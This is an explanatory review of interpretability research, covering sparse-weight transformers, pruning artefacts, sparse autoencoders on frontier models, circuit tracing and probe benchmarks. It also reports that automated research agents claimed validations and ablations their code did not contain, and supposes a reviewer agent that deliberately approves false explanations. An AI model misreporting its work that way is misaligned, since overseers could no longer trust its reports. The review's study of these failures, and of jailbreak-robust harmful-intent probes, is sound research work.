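Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. This suggests a weakness, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 pieces of text but only 0.02 among 100. A long list inside another list should therefore look like a simple list, and the model should close too few brackets.

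When the researchers tested the whole model, not just the circuit, it made the predicted mistake on long lists. They also got it to close too many brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. These results are much better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the predictions concerned unfamiliar inputs and could have been wrong. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, but that is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since a model can fail on long inputs for many reasons.

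The work increased quickly even across these simple tasks. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description had another 1,217. The researchers gave a rougher account of the circuit that tracks a variable's type, which they thought might be difficult to understand without data from the task.

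In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on chosen tasks. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text, and the places it excluded accounted for no more than 25%. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a passing rule.

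| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training data. The sparse model's advantage grew from about two to one to more than six to one under the stricter test, so sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have failed because the rules could describe only nearby words and not broader meanings.

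### The cost of sparse models

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Some inefficiencies could be fixed, but the researchers concluded that sparse models were unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

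*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that enlarging a model without increasing the number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was difficult. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and gives "no guarantee that this approach will extend to more capable systems". A forum post by the team, with the same title as the paper, describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which fits Gao's general case for ambitious interpretability.

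For the models that people use, the researchers tried *bridges*. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with translators at every layer to convert the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back. Training rewarded outputs close to the dense model's, and included mixed runs in which one model started the computation and the other finished it. A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change back to the dense model.

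In the quotation task, changing the channel for the type of mark from double to single made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change had a smaller effect on a second task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues called the results preliminary. The results show that the models share a usable representation of the quotation mark, but the dense model may process it in different steps, because steering can work even when researchers don't understand the mechanism.

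*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image classifiers, concluded that the simpler method of deleting weights from a dense model after training made the weights more modular but not the computation. It also notes that a circuit can be smaller because it reproduces the model less accurately, so circuit sizes are comparable only at equal accuracy. Gao and colleagues had taken this precaution by comparing circuits at the same loss.

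Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each weight matrix of a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices. After replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the result, they matched the loss of a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. Their method used about 21 million pieces of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch. They also tried it on a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices, so errors could not build up across layers.

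Their comparison also raised a problem for sparse training. On two of the four tasks, including the indirect-object task, ablating the circuit found in the sparse-trained model made almost no difference or improved the score, so that circuit could not have been necessary. But the researchers had trained this sparse model themselves, without the sparse activations that Gao and colleagues used, and had chosen circuit parts by estimating each part's effect. Gao and colleagues had found that their learned pruning produced much smaller circuits than choosing parts by a similar estimate. The failure may therefore come from the circuit-finding method rather than from sparse training.

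### Circuits that the model does not use

Gao and colleagues accepted that mean ablation is not a full test of faithfulness. Their circuits did not fully meet the stricter standard of *causal scrubbing*. This test replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with real values from other inputs instead of an average, and also swaps activations that supposedly have the same meaning.

A researcher outside OpenAI then replicated the work on three language tasks and found more serious problems, though the basic result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. But the same pruning procedure could find a circuit for something there was no reason to expect the model to do.

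In the ordinary task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's. In a nonsense version, it had to use "is" for men and "when" for women. Pruning still found a circuit for the nonsense version that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared to about 10 for the ordinary task. The larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, and a reader who saw only that circuit could easily conclude that the model contained a mechanism for the nonsense rule.

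Deleting parts of a network can create a behaviour because many parts cancel each other out. Suppose one component pushes towards the word "when" and another pushes against it equally strongly. Their effects cancel in the whole model, but if the search deletes only the opposing component, the remaining circuit will strongly tend to write "when". A search through thousands of components has many chances to find such combinations.

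Pruning also changed the mechanism on sensible tasks. In the original model, an attention head used for pronouns focused on the name. In the pruned version, it spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence and worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on every word except the name. The circuit therefore omitted a crucial step. Other nodes changed meaning after pruning. For example, one separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

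The clearest practical failure was in a simplified indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the shop, Mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. That shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender.

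The original model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs got almost every same-gender sentence wrong. Anyone using such a circuit to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs would have expected the opposite of what it did, even though the circuit had passed the test on familiar ones.

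Part of the cause seems to be a step that rescales activations just before the model's output. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step magnifies what remains, and a few minor components can then appear to do the whole task. Keeping the scale at its original value produced much larger circuits. This improved results on same-gender sentences in the larger model but worsened them in the smaller one.

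The researcher said that these results show a problem with the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. They also do not refute OpenAI's published circuits, because the replication used different tasks and set ablated activations to zero instead of their average. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with circuits of around 100 nodes even for simple pronouns. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model, which a false circuit probably would not have done.

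A possible remedy is to ablate many combinations of the parts outside a circuit instead of always ablating all of them. Some combinations would leave the opposing component in the example above active, so the false circuit would fail the test. Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with dense models, because nobody knows whether the 16-fold difference would hold under the stricter test.

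### What carries over to other models

The best of these results show that at least some trained networks can be explained in detail, which is evidence against the view that no neural network can be explained.

The successes on small models are not a representative sample. Researchers chose tasks with simple algorithms, trained some of the networks to be easy to read, and picked the circuits that looked most promising. These successes are a poor guide to how likely researchers are to succeed on a frontier model, where the safety problem determines which behaviour they need to understand and they cannot choose an easier one.

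Researchers need evidence from more than one model to claim that an explanation transfers. They could use the mechanism found in a small model to predict how a larger one works, then check the intermediate steps as well as the output. They have some evidence of this kind for induction heads, which they have found in models of many sizes. The evidence from modular addition is less reassuring, because changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism even in a model of the same size.

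Small models are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can build one in which they already know what the tool should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 could be active at a time. Most of the neurons they sampled had a clear meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They then tested whether an SAE could recover the directions that one layer's neurons wrote to the rest of the model, scoring the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

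The SAE scored 0.47 on average, even though the researchers had given it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output alone, scored 0.71. Neither figure establishes how the tools perform on a frontier model. A high score would only have shown that a tool can work in good conditions. But if a tool misses much of the structure in a case this favourable, people need strong evidence before relying on it where the answer is unknown.

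This five-layer network, trained on children's stories, performs a task closer to real language use than most artificial tasks, but it is still a toy model. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, Gao and colleagues thought that what more capable models do on complex tasks might have no simple description. Studying small models cannot settle this, because people already know how to describe most of the tasks that small models can perform.

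## What happened when the methods were applied to large models

Researchers have run most of these methods on large models, but the resulting explanations have covered only part of what the models do. Most of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which could study the internals of their own models.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied existing circuit methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. The researchers studied how it answers a multiple-choice question by writing the letter of the correct option. On a standard test with four options, the largest version chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the version with 7 billion parameters did so only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing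 would, so they had to study this behaviour in the large model.

The researchers studied how Chinchilla turns an answer into the corresponding letter, leaving aside how it finds the answer. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The researchers measured how much each of these components directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of them accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test these 45 together, they ran the model on one question but replaced the components' activations with those from another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question, so less than 1% of the components carried most of the information about which letter to write.

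The most interesting of the 45 heads were the "correct letter" heads, which find the right answer in the list of options and copy its letter. The researchers compressed the information these heads use to find the answer into three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that the three dimensions represented an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the questions.

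| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The three dimensions recovered only a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The model itself did poorly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, and warned that its labels were only approximately right. They thought the missing details would probably matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

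The Chinchilla study partly explained the last steps of one narrow skill, on six topics that the model handled particularly well. Nanda, a co-author, called the work a "many month manual slog" and guessed that circuits are messy in models of every size. If so, researchers could study the mess more quickly in small models. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small fits this guess, since it turned out to depend on neurons outside the published list of heads. The Chinchilla study could not test the guess because smaller versions of the model could not do the task.

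### Interpretability and size in vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) compared image models of different sizes. It used more than 120,000 responses to measure how well people could understand 767 individual units in nine models. In experiments of this kind, people look at images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then predict which of two new images will activate it more.

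None of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a model from almost a decade earlier. Increasing the size of the model or the dataset did not help, and the newest models seemed even harder to interpret. This is evidence against the hope that better models will represent the world in concepts that people recognise more easily.

The study provides less evidence about methods such as SAEs, because it tested the models' own units, not features extracted from them. The results also concern images. A unit that people can't interpret from example images may still have a simple role in the network's computation.

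### Sparse autoencoders on Claude and GPT-4

SAEs went from a toy setting to commercial models in eight months. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a single-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One major concern at the time was that the method would be impractical on the largest models.

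In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. This was Anthropic's medium-sized model, and the company has not disclosed its number of parameters. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each piece of text, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

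Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. Both teams had to deal with *dead* features, which never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
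| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

At Anthropic, the third SAE was eight times the size of the second but had only about four times as many working features. Gao and colleagues largely solved this engineering problem by using a different starting point for training and adding a training signal for dead features.

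Many of the features seemed meaningful. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that activated on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes in code. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value while the model read correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced. The feature therefore influenced what the model did, and the researchers had labelled it before running these tests.

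The researchers showed that strong activation of their chosen features reliably indicated the right concept. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature becomes active every time its concept is present. A deception monitor would need both properties, because it would miss a lie if the deception feature stayed inactive. The researchers also warned against reading much into the deception-related features they found. A model needs to represent lying to understand a novel, so what matters is when such a feature is active.

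### What the SAEs left out

To estimate how much the SAEs had missed, the Anthropic team checked them for concepts that Claude clearly knew. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. How often a concept occurred in the training data largely determined whether it had a feature. In an SAE with $N$ working features, a concept that occurred roughly once in every $N$ pieces of text had about an even chance of having its own feature. Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion pieces of text should therefore take about a billion working features.

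The computation required grows faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues noted that it depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would mean about 83 times as many features. If each feature has to occur a fixed number of times in the data, this would also require 83 times as much data, and so about 7,000 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that the data requirement grew more slowly on GPT-4, which would reduce the factor to about 1,500, but they expected that trend to break down eventually.

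The Anthropic team thought it was quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Claude had, so the team concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) similarly estimates that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features, and acknowledges that many of the 16 million features had no clear pattern.

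An SAE can capture information about a concept without having a feature for it. For example, a model can represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State, and an SAE that contains both can reproduce the relevant activations. This makes the list of features more useful for reconstruction than the borough test suggests, but someone searching it for one dangerous concept could still fail to find it.

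Gao and colleagues measured the loss of information more directly, by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure.

The two numbers differ because the older measure compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeroed activations is 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2. The SAE has recovered 98% of the difference. But training a model to a loss of 2.0 may take many times more computation than training one to 2.2, and the extra training is likely to add rare knowledge and difficult skills. An SAE can therefore score 98% and still lose much of what separates a frontier model from its predecessors.

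Gao and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with smaller models of the same design. With the same number of features active at once, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAE grew. This is the most direct evidence that larger models are harder to analyse with SAEs, though it concerns reconstruction error rather than how understandable the features are.

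Their results also suggest a limit that more features would not remove. They fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs. With 32 features active at once, it reduces to approximately:

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $L$ is the reconstruction error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation. The formula gives about 0.30 for 16 million features, 0.25 for a billion and 0.22 for a trillion. The last two figures are extrapolations far beyond any SAE the team trained. But if the formula holds, most of the error at 16 million features would remain however large the SAE became. Allowing 128 active features lowers this minimum error only to about 0.18 and makes each explanation longer.

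Gao and colleagues suggested that the remaining error might include random noise, which nobody needs to explain, or structures that an SAE cannot represent. If it includes such structures, part of the claim behind SAEs would be wrong.

Neither team had a direct measure of success. The Anthropic researchers tried a change to the training objective that improved their usual scores but made the features less interpretable, and they did not know why.

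### Circuit tracing

An SAE on one layer lists some of the features there, but it does not show how the model computes them or what it does with them. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *circuit tracing* to follow features from the prompt to the answer. The method explains one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs.
2. For the chosen prompt, they put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. They add an *error term* at each place to make up the difference between a transcoder's output and the real one. The result is a *local replacement model*.
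3. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had on this prompt, along with the factors that rescale the activations. Every remaining effect is then a simple sum.
4. They draw an *attribution graph*, whose arrows record how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
5. They remove the weakest arrows, then group the remaining features by meaning and interpret the result.

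*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model with 4 billion parameters, gives the strength of an arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

In this formula, $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. For example, a model might be asked to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. If a feature for California has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 to the answer "Sacramento", it contributes 2 points. If other features contribute 1 point and the error terms contribute 3, the graph accounts for half of the answer's score.

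The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the explanation is good. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for the prompt being studied, because researchers calculate the error terms from that prompt. Even a useless transcoder would produce a perfect match, since the error terms would correct everything it got wrong. To test a graph, researchers have to go back to the original model, change the features the graph identifies, and check that the answer changes as predicted.

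Fixing the attention patterns leaves another large gap in the graphs. A graph can show that an attention head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. This was the main thing Lieberum and colleagues wanted to explain about the correct letter heads in Chinchilla. A graph of the same behaviour could show that a head had copied the letter B without showing how the model identified B as correct.

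Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Even in those cases, the graphs left much of the computation unexplained. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A commercial model may answer millions of prompts a day, so researchers could examine only a tiny sample this way.

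A success rate of one quarter can still be valuable for discovery, but it is too low for an audit that has to rule something out. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of what counted as satisfying.

Some later work uses the graphs to test a claim stated in advance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study of whether language models plan rhymes before they write them. The study counts a model as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. Such a result can be convincing even if the graph omits much of the model, because each condition could have failed.

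### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also tried to avoid the long list of features by having a language model describe activations in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues review several such methods. *Patchscopes* uses the model's existing abilities by copying an activation into a prompt designed to elicit a description of what it represents. *LatentQA* adds training to make a model better at answering questions about activations.

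These methods could save a lot of labour, since a researcher can ask what a model is representing, but the description may be invented. Suppose a model is assessing a loan application. The describing model might detect that the text concerns a loan and write that the first model is weighing the applicant's income, because that is what usually happens. The description would sound right even if the first model was relying on the applicant's postcode.

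A *natural language autoencoder* offers a partial check. It has the same overall structure as an SAE, but uses a written description instead of a list of active features. One model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the original activations from the words alone. If the rebuilt activations are accurate, the description must have carried a lot of information about the originals.

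That still doesn't prove each sentence is true. The second model might ignore a false sentence, or rely on wording in a way a human reader would not notice. In the loan example, researchers could delete the sentence about income and check whether the rebuilt activations change. They would then need to alter the corresponding activations in the first model and see whether its decision changes, because a model may represent something it doesn't use.

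### Whether AI systems can supply the labour

People did much of the work in these studies by hand, and AI systems may be able to take it over. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 100 years of full-time work to label the 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest SAE. The Anthropic team has already used Claude 3 Opus to score how well a proposed label matched about 1,000 examples of a feature's activity.

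A model can label features quickly, but checking the labels is harder. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation that it was active at every "stop". Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, and 50 of these follow "don't" or "can't". The explanation correctly predicts all 50 places where the feature is active, but wrongly predicts activity at the other 950. Gao and colleagues expected this error to become more serious as SAEs grow, because the features become more specific. Checking fully for such false predictions with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method that could only describe patterns of words.

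Google DeepMind's interpretability team had mixed results with automatic labelling of features in 2024. Its Gemini model found a meaning for a feature that the team had thought uninterpretable, so a model can do more than save time. The team still advised caution because automatic labels might contain systematic biases. Random errors tend to average out over many features, but a labeller that consistently preferred harmless explanations would make errors in the same direction, which would be hard to notice in the totals.

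AI agents can now attempt whole studies as well as single labels. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for agents because the experiments run entirely on computers and an agent can test many of its claims by changing the model. General coding agents could already search for a circuit when told to. Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to deciding whether to trust the results.

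Tan and two colleagues were building another agent to review this work, which makes three kinds of check:

- whether the code carries out the plan that the first agent wrote;
- whether another agent can run the code again and get the same findings;
- whether the findings help to predict what happens in a new setting.

The reviews exposed basic failures. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on a list the agent itself had supplied. Others reported ablations that their code did not contain. A reader who saw only the agents' written reports would have found nothing wrong. Tan presented these as examples from unfinished work and gave no error rate. Newer agents may make such mistakes less often.

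The third check is the most valuable and the hardest to automate. In the Chinchilla study, the researchers found the limits of their explanation by replacing the letters A to D with random letters. An agent could run hundreds of such variations in the time a person needs for a few, which might greatly shorten a project that took many months. Someone still has to decide under which changes a good explanation should remain true, and Tan noted that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

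Automation could also make a weak test more harmful. The pruning procedure that found a circuit for a nonsense rule about "is" and "when" had met its target for accuracy. An agent that runs the same procedure on thousands of behaviours could produce thousands of tidy circuits without showing which ones the model really uses. Using agents also doesn't reduce the computation needed, unless they discover more efficient algorithms, and the Anthropic team considered the amount needed for a complete list of features untenable.

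The reviewing agent needs checking too, and Tan said that nobody yet knew how to do this. Like other interpretability tools, it could be tested on small models whose mechanisms researchers already know, with some deliberately false explanations mixed in. This would catch careless reviewers, but false explanations of a frontier model may be subtler. Tan also suggested using interpretability research to study whether agents deliberately underperform or sabotage their work, which matters because a misaligned reviewer could approve a false explanation on purpose.

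## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A method can run on a large model and return millions of readable features without helping anyone with a practical problem. For most of 2024, SAE researchers had no good way to tell whether this was happening. They judged new designs mainly by how closely an SAE with a given number of active features reconstructed the model's activations. This measure was convenient because it doesn't require a list of the features a model really uses, which nobody has. But it measures only reconstruction, and many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

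Progress on this measure did not clearly carry over to other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on the features from eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with more features active at once also gave better probes, although the usual measure counts fewer active features as an advantage.

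### SAEs tested against known and random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the measure on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

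When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 true features. One of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs reproduced 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%.

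Almost all the features the SAEs found were common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reproduce much of the variation without learning the rest. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the feature of interest may be rare, such as one active only when a model deceives its user.

For a real model the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues checked how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

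- **Fixed directions:** every feature kept a random direction throughout training.
- **Nearly fixed directions:** a feature could move at most 37 degrees from its random starting direction.
- **Fixed triggers:** the combination of activations to which each feature responds stayed random.

The table gives the results for one common design. The probing scores measure the accuracy of a probe that uses one or five features. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same.

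| Test | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with nearly fixed directions also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Yet it could hardly have found the model's own features, because if a true feature can point in any direction, the chance that it lies within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 1 in $10^{315}$.

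The table supports a weaker claim than Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their random baselines match trained SAEs. The best restricted version differs from row to row, and none matches the trained SAE throughout. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at single-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Training therefore helps, but a good score on any one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues presented the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

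### Detecting harmful intent

A more direct test of whether SAEs are useful is to try them on a task people already care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in an experiment published in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious safety goals, SAEs should already make possible something that was difficult without them.

The team trained probes to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when it included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to stop a model from refusing. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts used different jailbreaks, and some only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE features to do well because it would rely on the relevant concepts,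 while an ordinary probe could pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts than probes that used SAE features. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 was almost perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

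This was partly because the SAEs lost information. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. The probes trained on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. An average reconstruction error would not have revealed the larger drop on unfamiliar prompts.

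The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used SAE features to find flaws in its data before training the final probes, and correcting those flaws also helped the ordinary probe. For example, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The ordinary probe was also nearly perfect, so SAEs could have done much worse than it on this task but not much better.

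### The argument over what probing tests measure

Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, argued in an exchange on X, later copied under the post, that a complete and clear decomposition into concepts should have done better at this task. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and did not really test SAEs. He argued that this hypothesis could be false for any interpretability method, however good its features. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

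Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the ordinary probe, but that a large gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts. He said this experiment alone had not changed his mind about SAEs. It was one of several disappointing results that led his team to reduce its work on them.

Smith and colleagues had partly conceded Marks's point in their post. They were no longer sure that even the best possible SAE would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may contain the accidental patterns as clearly as the relevant ones. Their results could not distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the SAEs were poor.

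A reader of the post raised the related problem that the model might have its own concept that resembles harmful intent but doesn't match the labels people gave the prompts. An SAE that found this concept would score lower even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested asking SAEs to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classify the prompt. That would better test whether SAEs describe the model. But a company that wants to block harmful prompts needs a detector that follows the company's own definition of harm, so the DeepMind result still matters in practice.

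### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, because any single task could be a bad match for SAEs. In each, they used a probe to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

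They used a method called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the probing method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. They then compared the two picks on separate test data. This comparison measures how much someone who already has good tools would gain from an SAE, which is close to what a practitioner needs to know.

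With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can do this when it looks best on the validation data and then does worse on the test. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more helpful in four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
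|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples were positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels were corrupted | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar data | Changed the language, names or style in eight datasets | Worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the usual linear probe, because the validation data would have been a poor guide to test performance.

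One of the failures on unfamiliar data bears on Marks's objection. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature represented something narrower than its label suggested, so this result does not show that relying on one sensible concept fails in general. The SAE may still have described the model accurately, if the model represents the English phrase separately, but the label would have misled anyone who trusted it.

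The researchers also asked a language model to identify irrelevant features, which they then removed from the probes. Marks considered this kind of experiment, which selects features by their meaning, a fair test of interpretability. Removing the features raised the scores on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed.

SAEs did have an advantage on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote far more often than a logistic regression probe did, presumably because the probe had learned to reproduce wrong labels from its training data. But on the whole test set, the two were about equally accurate.

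### How a better baseline can reverse the verdict

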